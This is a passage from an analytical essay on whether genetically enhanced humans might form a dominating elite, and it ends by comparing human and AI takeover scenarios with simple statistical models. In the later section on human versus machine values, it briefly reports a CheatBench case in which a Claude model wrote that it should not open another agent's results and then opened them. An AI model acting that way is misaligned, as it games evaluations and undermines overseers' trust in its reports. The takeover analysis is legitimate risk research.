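These figures may be too high, because some of the correlation reflects family background and because ability seems to matter less at the very top. They would be too low if enhanced people helped one another, or if they worked in a field such as mathematics, where ability counts for more than in business. Still, the size of the minority matters a great deal. Silver's 10 percent could hold close to half of the top posts without conspiring, while 1 percent would hold a noticeable but small share.

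British private schools already give their pupils an advantage of about this size. They educate around 7 percent of the population, but their former pupils held 39 percent of the country's top jobs in 2019, according to *Elitist Britain*, a report by the Sutton Trust and the Social Mobility Commission. A former pupil was therefore about eight times as likely as anyone else to hold such a job. Many people in Britain think this is unfair, but the country has competitive elections, and governments full of former private-school pupils regularly lose them.

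The calculation is least reliable for the largest gains. Taken literally, it implies that even if 2,400 people gained 105 points each, only about 390 of them would qualify for top posts, compared with 50,000 unenhanced people in a country of 50 million. But someone that far outside the human range might not pursue an ordinary career. They might be able to invent things that nobody else could, which a study of Swedish executives can't rule out.

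### Whether they would act together

People who hold many of the best jobs can use them to rule only if they cooperate, and there are reasons to doubt that enhanced people would. The first enhanced people would have unenhanced parents and often unenhanced brothers and sisters. They would also differ in nationality, religion and politics. Even Silver's GenRich are divided into lines of athletes, scientists, musicians and businessmen.

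Age might also divide enhanced people. *Enhancement and Obsolescence* (Sparrow 2015) argues that if the technology kept improving quickly, each group of enhanced people would risk losing to the next in competition for important social goods. A person who gained 20 points in 2050 might have more to fear from people who gained 40 points in 2060 than from anyone unenhanced. Sparrow offers this as an objection to enhancement, since it would trap everyone in a race. Such competition would also make enhanced people less likely to form a united and lasting class.

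Very clever people today do not form a bloc. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, one commenter observes that almost nobody with an IQ above 145 is doing anything about the danger from AI, and concludes that the ability to think strategically has surprisingly little to do with intelligence. Such people may have good reasons to work on other things. Still, if high intelligence alone led people to organise around a shared interest, we would expect to see some sign of it by now.

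The best argument on the other side is Benson-Tilsen's suggestion that a large first cohort might form a close community. This is plausible, since the members might have attended the same special schools, taken part in the same follow-up studies and read the same newspaper articles about themselves. They would also share the experience of being enhanced, which nobody outside the cohort would have.

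His main concern is that they would all make the same mistakes. Many might go into the same field, and he particularly worries that they would choose AI research, which offers money, status and interesting puzzles. They might also be bad at taking advice, and overconfident because they had always been cleverer than the people around them. A thousand independent experts would probably catch a mistake that a thousand people with the same upbringing and the same friends would miss.

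Benson-Tilsen says he does not believe in all the dangers he lists, since he was trying to test his own position. But this danger requires no unusual assumptions about human nature, and whoever runs an enhancement programme can easily reduce it by not bringing the children up together.

### How they might come to control institutions

In a democracy, an enhanced minority of 1 percent would have 1 percent of the votes. Intelligence would help its members draft laws, find loopholes and argue persuasively, but they would need many unenhanced allies to win an election or change a constitution. Those allies would want something in return and could later withdraw their support.

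A smarter minority is more likely to gain power through other people's deference than through a plot. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the public might trust the first cohort of enhanced people too much, and that the cohort might be especially good at persuading the public to let it do something dangerous. Suppose enhanced economists had been right about the last three recessions. A government that overruled them would look foolish, and within a generation it might be consulting them about everything. Each decision to defer might have been sensible when it was made, but unenhanced officials would gradually lose the knowledge they needed to disagree.

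Ordinary checks would also work less well. Benson-Tilsen notes that society has no experience of regulating such people, and might be worse at noticing when they were lying or mistaken and at punishing them when they did wrong. An auditor has to understand the accounts to check them, so the problem grows with the size of the gain in intelligence. Institutions already cope with people who have an IQ of 150, because there are enough of them to work for regulators as well as banks. At an IQ of 205, regulators might have nobody to hire except other members of the cohort.

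### What happens if it comes to force

Clever people have invented terrible weapons without gaining control of them. The Manhattan Project employed many of the best physicists alive, but the bomb they built belonged to the United States government. In July 1945, 70 of the project's scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it on Japan without first giving the Japanese a chance to surrender, but the petition never reached him. The government had the money, the factories and the soldiers, and the scientists could not make it listen.

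Some small groups have conquered or governed much larger ones. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Historians can explain his victory without assuming that the Spaniards were more intelligent. He had steel weapons and horses, but he also had tens of thousands of indigenous allies who hated Aztec rule, and smallpox killed a large part of the city's population before the final siege.

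British rule in India is a closer parallel, because Britain chose its officials there partly for their intelligence. From 1855, candidates for the Indian Civil Service had to pass a difficult competitive examination. By 1900 about a thousand of them ran a government that ruled nearly 300 million people. But they depended on Britain's navy and industrial economy, on an army in which Indian soldiers outnumbered British ones by about two to one, and on Indian princes and hundreds of thousands of Indian clerks and policemen. British rule ended in 1947, after the Second World War had left Britain almost bankrupt and it could no longer count on Indians to cooperate.

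In both cases the conquerors succeeded because their opponents were divided and many local people were willing to fight or work for them. An enhanced minority would also need divided opponents and local support. Intelligence would help its members find allies and play their enemies off against one another, so these cases do not show that they would fail. But a plausible account of a violent takeover has to explain who would do the fighting. An elite with armed machines might not need human soldiers, which is a separate problem.

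### The danger to enhanced people

The first enhanced people would be children for nearly two decades, so if there is violence between the two groups, unenhanced people will have the first opportunity to commit it. Annas and his colleagues acknowledge the danger to enhanced people as well as the danger from them. In the preamble to their draft treaty, they express concern that genetically altered people would be "treated unequally or deprived of their human rights". Bostrom takes discrimination against modified people more seriously than war.

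Economic success would not protect a smarter minority. By the early 1970s Ugandans of Asian descent made up about 1 percent of the country's population and ran much of its trade. In 1972 the dictator Idi Amin gave most of them 90 days to leave and handed their businesses to his supporters. Their money and skills were no defense because Amin controlled the army. Many governments have found it useful to blame a prosperous minority for their country's troubles, and people whose parents had paid for their advantages would be an easy target.

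Persecution could also help create the elite that people fear. Benson-Tilsen suggests that if enhancement is controversial and enhanced people become targets, they may become antisocial, selfish or reckless. Persecution would also give enhanced people who otherwise have little in common a strong reason to organise. A register of enhanced people might help researchers study their health and behaviour, but a hostile government could use it to find them. Without such records, people who began as selected embryos would be hard to identify, because each would have a combination of genes that their parents could have produced naturally.

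### How price and law decide who gets access

Well-off families in rich countries can already afford embryo screening. In 2025 the American company Orchid charged $2,500 for each embryo it screened, and Nucleus Genomics sold a package that included IQ predictions for about $6,000. Herasight, which also predicts IQ, charged up to $50,000. Parents also have to pay for IVF, which often costs $15,000 or more a cycle in the United States. These services add a few IQ points at most, so their customers will not become a ruling class, but the same families would be the first to get a stronger form of enhancement.

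Heritable editing, which changes genes that a child will pass on, faces much stricter laws. By January 2020 more than 50 countries restricted it, according to the *Geneva Statement on Heritable Human Genome Editing* (2020). They included 29 that had ratified the Oviedo Convention, a binding 1997 Council of Europe treaty on medicine and human rights. *Germline Engineering and Human Rights* notes that this treaty is unusual in aiming to protect the human species as well as individuals. China made implanting edited embryos a crime in 2021. Since 2015, the US Congress has effectively banned trials involving such embryos by using the annual budget to stop the drug regulator from considering them. In May 2025, three scientific and industry bodies in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium on heritable editing.

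Such laws can be hard to enforce. Silver pointed out that building a nuclear weapon takes billions of dollars and materials that governments control, while a genetics clinic could operate as a small business anywhere in the world. Two news reports from late 2025 partly support his point. In November the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Preventive, an American embryo-editing company, had looked into working in the United Arab Emirates. In December the *Guardian* reported that some patients in Britain, where clinics are not allowed to choose embryos by polygenic score, were obtaining their embryos' genetic data and sending it to Herasight for analysis.

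Fukuyama replies that nobody thinks robbery and murder should be legal because some people get away with them. He is right that a law can be useful even if some people break it, but the people who evade a ban on enhancement would be those rich enough to travel and willing to break rules. Benson-Tilsen thinks parents like that might pass on their overconfidence or lack of scruple. Their children would also have a secret to keep, which would give them a reason to stick together.

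A ban is therefore the policy most likely to produce a small elite, but that elite would also be weak. If 0.1 percent of children were born abroad with 30 extra IQ points, they would eventually hold less than 1 percent of top posts, on the middle assumption in the table. A ban fails badly only if the gains are enormous, or if a government secretly runs the programme and gives the enhanced people powerful positions.

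Subsidies work in the opposite way, by making enhancement so common that the enhanced are no longer a small minority. Annas and his colleagues dismissed equal access as "pie in the sky" in a world where fewer than one person in ten could get modern medical care. That objection is strong for the world as a whole but weaker for a single rich country. If IVF and screening cost $25,000 per child, covering all of the roughly 3.6 million babies born each year in the United States would cost about $90 billion, around a tenth of what the country spends on its schools. Many parents would refuse, since IVF is unpleasant and some people object to it on religious grounds. Their refusal would leave an unenhanced minority with problems of its own, but it would not give power to a few wealthy families.

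For anyone who fears a genetic elite, the worst policy may be to permit a powerful technology and let the market distribute it. If only the richest tenth of parents could afford a 30-point gain, their children might eventually hold 40 percent of the top posts, and many would already have family money and connections. A subsidy would do the most good while the technology was that expensive, and it would have to start early. If a government waited until the technology was cheap, a generation of children from wealthy families would already have grown up enhanced, and some of them would help decide whether to share it.

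## Whether enhanced people would want to dominate others

An enhanced minority that could take power might not want to. Nobody can study the motives of enhanced people yet, so the best available evidence comes from people who are naturally very intelligent. That evidence is mildly reassuring about the average enhanced person, but much less so about the rare dangerous one, who could cause some kinds of disaster alone.

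### How clever people treat one another

Economists often study cooperation with a game called the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In one common version, each player earns 48 points if both cooperate and 25 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 50 and the cooperator 12. In a single round, defecting earns a player more whatever the other does, so two selfish players would both defect and earn less than if they had cooperated.

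Playing repeatedly with the same partner changes this, because a player can punish a defector in later rounds. Suppose there is always a 75 percent chance of another round, so a game lasts four rounds on average, and your partner cooperates until you defect, then never cooperates again. You would earn an average of 192 points by always cooperating, compared with 125 by always defecting: 50 in the first round and 25 in each of an average of three more rounds.

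Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used this game to compare people of higher and lower intelligence. They gave British university students a pattern-puzzle test and, without telling them why, put the higher scorers in one group and the lower scorers in another. Two days later the students played for 45 minutes, with a new partner from their own group for each new game. At first the two groups cooperated about equally often. By the end, the higher scorers were cooperating 80 to 90 percent of the time and the lower scorers about 40 percent.

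The higher scorers do not seem to have been kinder. In a questionnaire afterwards, they were no more likely to say that they cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice. They were just less likely to defect right after both players had cooperated. When the chance of another round was only 50 percent, so that they had less future cooperation to lose, they cooperated about as rarely as the lower scorers in all but one session. Agreeableness, a personality trait that includes altruism and trust, raised cooperation by about 10 percentage points at the start, but most of the difference disappeared as the students gained experience.

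The experiment suggests that clever people are better at cooperating when cooperation benefits them. This is good news if enhanced people need everyone else's goodwill, but we can infer little from it about how they would treat people who could not retaliate. When Proto and colleagues mixed students of different abilities, they found no sign that the cleverer ones exploited the others. But the students did not know one another's scores, whereas many people would know who was enhanced.

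In *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, 2021), a hundred students in Germany played the same prisoner's dilemma, but in half the sessions each player could see roughly how their partner had scored on the puzzle test. Among players who had outscored their partner, this information cut the odds of opening with cooperation by more than three-quarters. The lower scorers played much as they did without it, so they more often got the 12 points for cooperating with a partner who defected. But the higher scorers did not earn significantly more by defecting, and they mostly went back to cooperating in the second half of the session.

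In another game, the two players earned nothing unless they agreed on one of two outcomes, each of which favoured a different player. When the favoured player got 48 points and the other got 25, knowing the test scores made the cleverer player push harder for the better share. When the shares were 48 and 12, the cleverer player gave way more often, and the lower scorers earned more than when nobody knew the scores. Clever people can evidently be greedy or generous towards people they know to be less clever, depending on the situation. The stakes were tiny, since students took home about 12 euros on average. The most worrying result is from the first game, because the higher scorers tried defecting as soon as they learned they were ahead, and stopped only after it failed to earn them more.

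### Exploitative personalities and crime

Psychologists use the term "dark triad" for three personality traits linked to exploiting others: narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. If intelligent people were especially prone to these traits, that would be a strong argument against enhancement. *General Intelligence and the Dark Triad* (Michels, 2022) combined 143 studies and found almost no connection between intelligence and the three traits. The correlation was about −0.08 for psychopathy, based on about 34,000 people, and about 0.02 for the other two traits, which is too close to zero to distinguish from chance. *A Meta-Analytic Review of the Dark Triad-Intelligence Connection* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues), an earlier review of 48 samples, also found no consistent link and rejected the "evil genius" hypothesis.

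Enhanced people could still be dangerous. Suppose 1 in 100 people is a psychopath, and raising intelligence reduces psychopathy as much as the correlation suggests. A gain of 30 IQ points would then cut the rate to about 1 in 150. A cohort of 49,000 enhanced children would still include more than 300 psychopaths, and they would be much cleverer than most psychopaths are now. The reduction may not even affect the people we should fear most, because Michels found that intelligence was negatively related to the impulsive, criminal side of psychopathy but unrelated to its charming, manipulative side.

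History also shows that high intelligence does not prevent extreme cruelty. Before the main Nuremberg trial in 1945, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave the accused Nazi leaders IQ tests. Their average was about 128, and Hermann Göring scored 138. These scores are not evidence that intelligence makes people cruel, because we would expect men who had risen to the top of a large modern state to be cleverer than average.

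Studies of crime are more encouraging. *Evaluating and reformulating the developmental taxonomic theory of antisocial behaviour*, a review of research on delinquency, puts the average IQ of delinquents about 8 points below that of other young people. The gap was 17 points for those who had been in trouble since childhood and only 1 point for those who misbehaved temporarily as teenagers. Researchers disagree about how much low IQ contributes to delinquency, since children who skip school may learn less and try less hard on the test.

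Ttofi, Farrington and colleagues combined studies that followed children over many years. Among children whose circumstances put them at high risk of offending, those with higher intelligence had about 2.3 times the odds of staying out of serious trouble. Among low-risk children the figure was 1.3, and the true effect might have been zero. The first enhanced children would probably have wealthy parents and comfortable homes, so this evidence suggests that extra intelligence would improve their behaviour less than it would improve the behaviour of high-risk children.

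Criminal records may also understate offending by clever people, who are presumably better at avoiding arrest. Oleson (2016), in *Criminal Genius*, avoided this problem by asking 465 people with an average IQ of about 149, and 756 others who averaged 115, which of 72 offences they had committed. According to Oleson and Chappell, in *Self-reported violent offending among subjects with genius-level IQ scores*, the high-IQ group reported higher rates for a set of eight violent acts, which ranged from making serious threats to homicide but also included attempting suicide.

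This study is almost the only direct evidence about crime at that level of intelligence, but it is weak. Quartz reported that most of the high-IQ group belonged to a society that admits only people with very high scores, and that a few were in prison. People who join such societies may be unusual in other ways, and nobody checked whether they were telling the truth. The study is a good reason not to assume that crime keeps falling indefinitely as IQ rises, but it isn't a good reason to think that the trend reverses.

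The data on personality stop at an even lower IQ. Michels looked for a bend in the relationship between intelligence and psychopathy and found none, but the people in that analysis had an average IQ of 93. Even if psychopathy became common above 160, the analysis would have missed it. The method of enhancement might also change people's interests or values, as Benson-Tilsen notes in *HIA and X-risk part 2*. For example, genetic edits that raised IQ might make people colder or more anxious, and studies of naturally clever people would not show this.

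Crime is also an imperfect measure of the wish to dominate, since a politician who wants to abolish elections may never have stolen anything and a shoplifter may have no interest in ruling anybody. The evidence as a whole suggests that gains of up to about 50 points would probably leave most people roughly as decent as they are now.

### Why a few dangerous people might be enough

The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think ordinary decency is not enough to prevent catastrophe. Their 2008 article, *The Perils of Cognitive Enhancement and the Urgent Imperative to Enhance the Moral Character of Humanity*, starts from the claim that it is easier to harm people than to benefit them. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they point out that almost anyone with a car could kill several people by driving into a crowd, while few of us ever get the chance to save that many. As science advances,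 one person can do more harm. They argue that cognitive enhancement would speed up science and put its most dangerous products within reach of more people, increasing the risk of catastrophe even if only a tiny fraction of people were malicious.

A simple model shows how this works. If N people are each able to cause a disaster, and each has a small chance p of doing so in a given year, the chance of at least one disaster that year is

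1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to N × p while that product is small. Suppose causing the disaster takes an IQ of 175, and that each person above that level has a 1 in 10 million chance of causing it each year. Both numbers are invented. The table uses the same naive count of very clever people as before and asks what happens if everyone in the world becomes smarter.

| Gain for everyone | People above 175 | Chance of disaster in a year | Chance over 50 years |
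|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,350 | 0.02% | 1.2% |
| 5 points | 12,600 | 0.13% | 6% |
| 15 points | 260,000 | 2.6% | 73% |

A gain of 15 points multiplies the number of people who could cause the disaster by about 110, because a small shift in an average greatly changes the number of people at the extremes. To cancel this out, each of those people would have to become about 110 times less likely to cause it. Greater ability might also increase p, since cleverer plotters make fewer mistakes, and doubling p would roughly double the yearly risk.

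The model also shows that this danger has very different causes from the danger of a ruling elite. If only 49,000 children gained 50 points each, the number of people above 175 would double and the 50-year risk would rise from 1.2 to 2.3 percent. Giving everyone 15 points would raise the risk far more. Wide access is the best protection against a genetic ruling class, but on Persson and Savulescu's argument it is also the quickest way to produce more people who could destroy a city or start a pandemic. A government that subsidised enhancement to prevent a ruling class would also need a plan for that danger.

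The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo shows why ability matters. It had plenty of money, trained scientists and a leader who wanted mass death. In 1993 it sprayed anthrax over part of Tokyo, but nobody is known to have fallen ill, because it used a harmless vaccine strain. In 1995 it released sarin, a nerve agent, on the Tokyo subway and killed 13 people, but the sarin was impure, and a more competent group might have killed thousands.

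The model's weakest assumption is that defenses would not improve. If 260,000 people could cause the disaster, hundreds of thousands of equally clever people could work on vaccines, detection and policing. If they stopped 99 percent of the attempts that would otherwise succeed, the risk would return to roughly its original level.

Benson-Tilsen goes further in *HIA and X-risk part 1*, arguing that extra brainpower should help people who are trying to do good more than people who are trying to do harm. He agrees that it is easier to hurt than to help, but he takes this as a reason for his view, since good outcomes need more understanding than bad ones. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but useful surgery takes a great deal of understanding. He adds that a person who wants to cause a disaster can keep trying until something works, while those who want to prevent it may have to get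 it right the first time, which takes careful thought.

Which side is right depends on the kind of harm. Benson-Tilsen's argument works well for harms that are already easy to cause. A person of average intelligence can drive a car into a crowd, and a genius would do it no better. The argument works badly when causing the harm requires solving a difficult scientific problem, as it did for Aum. A new biological weapon would pose such a problem, and this is the sort of disaster that worries Persson and Savulescu most. Defenders would have more people and money than attackers but would need time to build defences, so the risk would probably be highest soon after the number of very able people began to rise.

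### Whether better morals could keep up

Persson and Savulescu concluded that research into raising intelligence must go together with research into "moral enhancement", the use of drugs, genetics or other biomedical methods to make people behave better. They think our moral instincts evolved for life in small groups and work badly now that we can harm strangers on the other side of the world. On this view, the danger comes from ordinary selfishness as well as malice. They accept that effective moral enhancement is probably a long way off, and see this as a reason against raising intelligence in the near future, though not necessarily a decisive one.

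The philosopher John Harris replied in *Moral Enhancement and Freedom* (2011) that a treatment that took away our freedom to do wrong would also take away the point of choosing to do right. He argued that the best way to improve people's morals is to improve their reasoning, because much bad conduct depends on false beliefs, such as those racists usually hold about the people they despise. Elizabeth Fenton made a more practical objection in *The Perils of Failing to Enhance* (2010), arguing that if effective moral enhancement requires great scientific progress, we may need cleverer scientists to develop it.

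Harris's first argument is weaker than it looks. Many people already find torturing a child so repellent that they could not do it, and few would say they lack freedom. Some evidence supports his second argument. Onraet and colleagues (2015) combined 23 studies and found a correlation of about −0.19 between cognitive ability and prejudice. But the correlation is small, and false beliefs are only part of the problem. A psychopath may understand that his victims suffer, and a bank robber knows that the money belongs to someone else.

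Moral enhancement has made little progress since 2008. In 2005, Kosfeld and colleagues gave men either a placebo or oxytocin, a hormone involved in childbirth and bonding, and asked how much money they would entrust to a stranger. Of the men given oxytocin, 45 percent handed over the maximum, compared with 21 percent of those given the placebo, which suggested that the hormone might make people more trusting. But Declerck and colleagues (2020) repeated the experiment with 677 people and found no overall effect. Even if oxytocin had worked, a clever psychopath would find a more trusting public easier to exploit.

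A different problem came up when Crockett and colleagues (2010) gave volunteers the antidepressant citalopram. The drug made them less willing to say they would harm one person to save several others. Some moral philosophers would call this an improvement and others a mistake, so a government that wanted to prescribe the drug would first have to choose between these views.

Parents could in principle select embryos for personality, but genetic scores predict personality much less well than IQ. If a score predicted 1 percent of the variance in agreeableness, choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos would raise the child's expected agreeableness by about 0.11 SD, enough to move a child from the 50th percentile to the 54th. The parents would also have to give up some or all of the gain in IQ, since the embryo with the highest score for agreeableness would rarely have the highest score for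 IQ.

Even if a treatment worked, the people who most need moral enhancement would be the least likely to want it. Persson and Savulescu recognised this and suggested that a safe method might have to be compulsory. But a state that could adjust everyone's morals would have the kind of power that people fear from an enhanced elite, and it might use that power to make its citizens obedient. For now, ordinary methods such as upbringing, law and close control of dangerous materials are much more promising.

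### Who would be enhanced first

The evidence on personality and crime describes clever people in general, but the first enhanced people would not be a random sample. Benson-Tilsen argues in *HIA and X-risk part 2* that because there are good reasons to be cautious about the technology, its early users may be people who tend to ignore such reasons. Adults who enhanced themselves might be reckless or selfish. Parents who enhanced their children might want to recruit them into a cause. A government that defied international pressure over enhancement would probably defy it over other dangerous technologies too. A government that forced people to be enhanced might also force them to work on whatever it wanted.

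He Jiankui, the first scientist to edit human embryos that became babies, fits this description. He had used forged ethics documents, and after he announced the birth of edited twins in 2018, a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. But nothing suggests that the parents were unusually ruthless. They had volunteered for a study that promised to protect their children from HIV, which the fathers carried.

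Children resemble their parents only weakly in personality. On questionnaires, a parent's scores and a child's correlate at only about 0.15, so if both parents were one SD more ruthless than average, we might expect the child to be about 0.3 SD more ruthless. That would roughly double the share of children who are as ruthless as the most ruthless 1 percent of people are now. This is worth worrying about in a large programme, but nearly all the children would still be less ruthless than that. Coercive governments are the more serious concern, because a state could choose the children, control their education and give them jobs in its army or secret police.

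Upbringing could also add to the overconfidence that worries Benson-Tilsen, who adds that enhanced people might be overconfident about when it is acceptable to break rules. There is some evidence that parents can encourage overconfidence. Brummelman and colleagues (2015) followed 565 Dutch children aged 7 to 11 for a year and a half. Children whose parents considered them more special than other children, and entitled to more, tended to become more narcissistic, while those with affectionate parents tended to develop healthy self-esteem instead.

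The effects were small, but parents who had paid for a gifted child might find it especially hard not to treat the child as superior. A programme could advise parents against this at almost no cost. It would be harder to stop newspapers and schools from telling the children they are superior.

### Ability without wisdom

People can also do great damage without wanting to dominate. In the discussion under *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Wei Dai, a cryptography researcher who has long written about AI risk, pointed out that almost nobody with an IQ above 145 is working on the danger from AI. Ten years ago one could say that such people had never thought about it, but he thinks that excuse no longer holds. If intelligence does so little for strategic competence (the ability to see which problems matter most and act accordingly), enhancement would not fix humanity's worst weakness and might give unwise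 people more and harder problems to deal with.

There is independent evidence that clever people can have poor judgment. Stanovich, West and Toplak (2013) reviewed research on "myside bias", the habit of judging evidence by whether it supports what one already believes, and found that intelligent people were about as prone to it as anyone else. But judgment is still partly related to intelligence. In forecasting tournaments run for American intelligence agencies, people who scored higher on intelligence tests predicted world events somewhat more accurately.

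Wei Dai's observation also has an innocent explanation. Suppose 2,000 people worldwide work on the danger from AI, and half of them have IQs above 145. If 11 million people have IQs that high, as the naive count suggests, each would be about 700 times as likely to do this work as someone with a lower IQ, but fewer than one in 10,000 would be doing it. So intelligence could make people much more likely to work on the danger from AI even if nearly all very clever people do something else.

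Benson-Tilsen replies that he is still thinking this question through, but expects to conclude that raising intelligence is very valuable. He adds that good parenting and a healthy intellectual culture for enhanced children to grow up in would also be very valuable. He had already argued in *HIA and X-risk part 1* that wisdom and judgment are difficult mental tasks, and that even good values depend on understanding, so greater intelligence should help with all of them. He is probably right that intelligence helps, but this doesn't answer the worry about timing. A gifted 20-year-old may be able to make a major discovery in chemistry long before having the experience to judge whether to publish it.

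Developers cannot select for wisdom instead, because nobody has a good test of it, let alone a genetic database built on one. Another commenter suggests that wisdom may be easier to teach than other mental abilities. If so, the two decades enhanced children spend growing up would be the best chance to influence how they use their intelligence.

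## Whether human values are safer than machine values

Even if few enhanced people wanted to dominate others, their values would still matter. Supporters of enhancement usually argue that such people would at least have human values, whereas a machine might value almost anything. Writers have debated this since the early 1990s, and one of the best known has changed his position considerably.

### From a "sinister elite" to "pre-aligned" humans

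Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, predicted that technology would produce minds greater than ours within about thirty years. He had hoped that amplifying human intelligence would be a safer route than AI, but he became unsure. Amplifying individuals, he wrote, "creates a rather sinister elite", because millions of years of evolution have led us to see competition as deadly. He thought a mind built from nothing might be much kinder. He was thinking mainly of closer links between people and computers, but the argument applies to any method that makes people more powerful without changing their instincts.

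In a talk, Vinge (2005) credited the worry to his friend Mike Gannis, who joked that the only person he would trust to become a god first was himself. Vinge accepted the rest of the argument. He suggested that governments encourage public research, since nobody can ban secret military work, and that as many people as possible benefit, since humanity as a whole is wiser than any one person. In *The Technological Singularity*, Vinge (2010) thought that extreme amplification would not be especially safe if it came abruptly, because humans are "naturally bloody-minded", but that it could also happen gradually.

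Besides bloody-mindedness, evolution gave us guilt, love of our children and a dislike of cheats, and a mind built from nothing would start without these too. So Vinge's argument gives us reason to think that a new mind could lack our vices, but no reason to expect it to have our virtues. No one has built such a mind, however. Developers train today's AI systems on enormous amounts of human writing, which is full of both our vices and our virtues.

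The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky was also sceptical of enhancement at first. In a chapter for the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) doubted that enhancing humans would be easier or safer than building AI. His main safety concern was that enhancement could cause madness. The brain did not evolve to be upgraded, and a small change in its chemistry can trigger schizophrenia. The further an enhancement pushes a brain beyond the range in which its parts evolved to work, the greater the danger of madness. He also considered an evil person with superhuman intelligence a global threat, because they might be creative enough to build a self-improving AI.

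Yudkowsky argues in his chapter that a nice human starts with all the moral complexity that goes into a friendly decision, while the builders of an AI would have to supply it. But he adds that engineers could design an AI with wide safety margins, which natural selection did not give the human brain. He was not strongly confident about which was safer.

The advantage Yudkowsky gave to machines depended on engineers designing them, but the technology did not develop that way. In their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and his co-author Nate Soares complain that companies "grow" AI systems without understanding them, when they ought to build them. They describe humans, by contrast, as "pre-aligned". They still expect the usual difficulty of getting employees to serve an organisation's purpose, even if the gains from enhancement were slow and modest, the people visibly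 altruistic and the institution good. They accept that this difficulty would matter far more in a group whose task was to create superintelligence.

Yudkowsky and Soares also answer the worry about sanity. They say enhanced researchers would only need to be clever enough to build an AI that was reliably on our side, not become superintelligences themselves. But the 2008 chapter points to a difficulty. Raising someone's IQ to 140 may be safe, but it achieves little, because many people already have an IQ that high. Only gains beyond the cleverest living people would give humanity an ability it lacks, and those gains put sanity at risk. The researchers Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind, a step or two beyond Einstein, would need gains of this kind.

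The claim that humans are "pre-aligned" is also only about typical people. The Nazi leaders at Nuremberg had the same kind of brain as their victims. Shared biology limits how strange a person's values can be, but the possible range still includes appalling ones. The evidence on naturally clever people suggests that gains of up to about 50 IQ points would not narrow that range, or widen it by much.

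Millidge argues that people are selfish and that power corrupts them, and he rejects the idea that humans have a head start over machines. In his view, the morals we would want a successor to have are mostly cultural. Societies developed them to keep people cooperating and pass them on through language, so a language model can learn them too. He also doubts that human values would survive a radical change in circumstances. Most past societies would regard ours as a moral disaster, and we might feel the same about our descendants, enhanced or not. If we define whatever future humans value as right, we could do the same for future machines.

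Millidge's point about changing values is a good one, and advocates of enhancement have no easy answer to it. His point about language is only half right, because a system can learn what people consider wrong and still do it. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, runs a test called CheatBench, in which researchers leave a file containing the answer where an AI system can find it. 24tv.ua's *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ* reports that a version of Anthropic's Claude Opus, after failing seven times to design a protein, found another agent's results, wrote in its log that it should not look at them or copy them, and then opened the file. Plenty of people would have done the same, but if Millidge counts the gap between what humans say and what they do against them, he should count it against machines too.

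### Comparing those who would seize power

Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, argues that we should compare the humans who would seize power with the machines that would. In the arguments so far, we compared a typical human with a typical machine, but a typical human does not take over the world. Davidson's essay, which he calls a rough research note, is about a person or small group using AI to take over.

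He thinks AI systems are nicer than people on average. Evolution often rewarded selfishness and cruelty, and ordinary life still does when nobody is looking. Developers reward their models for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can watch them much more closely than a society watches its members. But we know roughly how much human values vary, and very little about how much machine values might. A human or AI that took over would probably have unusually bad values for its kind, and if machine values vary more widely, the worst of them could be worse than the worst human values.

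Some invented numbers make this easier to follow. Give every agent a score for how good its values are, with the average human at 0 and a standard deviation of 1 among humans. Suppose machines are better on average, with a mean of 1, but vary more, with an SD of 3. Suppose also that only agents scoring below −2 would seize power. If the scores follow a normal curve, the average score of the agents below a cutoff is

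mean − SD × φ(z) / Φ(z), where z = (cutoff − mean) / SD

φ(z) is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ(z) is the share of the curve that lies below z. For humans, z is −2, and the average is 0 − 1 × 0.054/0.0228, or about −2.4. For machines, z is −1, and the average is 1 − 3 × 0.242/0.159, or about −3.6.

| Agents | Mean score | SD | Share who would seize power | Average score of that share |
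|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | −2.4 |
| Machines that vary as much as humans | 1 | 1 | 0.13% | −2.3 |
| Machines that vary twice as much | 1 | 2 | 6.7% | −2.9 |
| Machines that vary three times as much | 1 | 3 | 16% | −3.6 |

With an SD of 3, the machines have better values than humans on average, but a takeover by one of them would be much worse than a takeover by a human. If machines varied only as much as humans do, a machine takeover would be slightly less bad than a human one. It becomes the worse of the two when the machines' SD reaches about 1.2, which is not much more variation than humans have.

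Davidson asks how bad a takeover would be if it happened, but anyone deciding what to fund also needs to know how likely one is. The spread matters even more to that likelihood. A machine is seven times as likely as a human to be the kind of agent that would seize power if the standard deviation is 3, but only about one-seventeenth as likely if it is 1.

The table also leaves out that people's values vary from person to person, while copies of a model all share the same values. In a cohort of 49,000 people with ordinary human values, about 1,100 would score below −2, and the other 48,000 could help to stop them. A human programme is therefore almost certain to include some dangerous people, but very unlikely to include only dangerous people. A developer who trains one model and runs 49,000 copies draws from the distribution only once. On the widest assumption, there is an 84 percent chance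 that none of the copies would seize power and a 16 percent chance that all of them would.

### Why Davidson still fears people more

Despite this argument, Davidson leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. One reason is that whether an agent seizes power depends mainly on its restraint, by which he means its respect for law, property and other people's freedom, so a cutoff based on values is not quite the right test. Someone with good plans for humanity but no restraint might well try to take over, while a selfish person who respects the law would not. An AI takeover would therefore show that developers had failed to teach the AI restraint, but it would be weaker evidence that they had also failed to teach it to care about anything good.

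With the same numbers, suppose the least restrained 2.3 percent of humans and 16 percent of machines seize power, and restraint correlates with good values at only 0.3. The agents who seize power then fall below their group's average values by only 0.3 times as much as before. The humans average 0 − 0.3 × 2.4, or −0.7, and the machines average 1 − 0.3 × 4.6, or −0.4. The machines that seize power have better values on average than the humans who do, as long as the correlation is below about 0.45.

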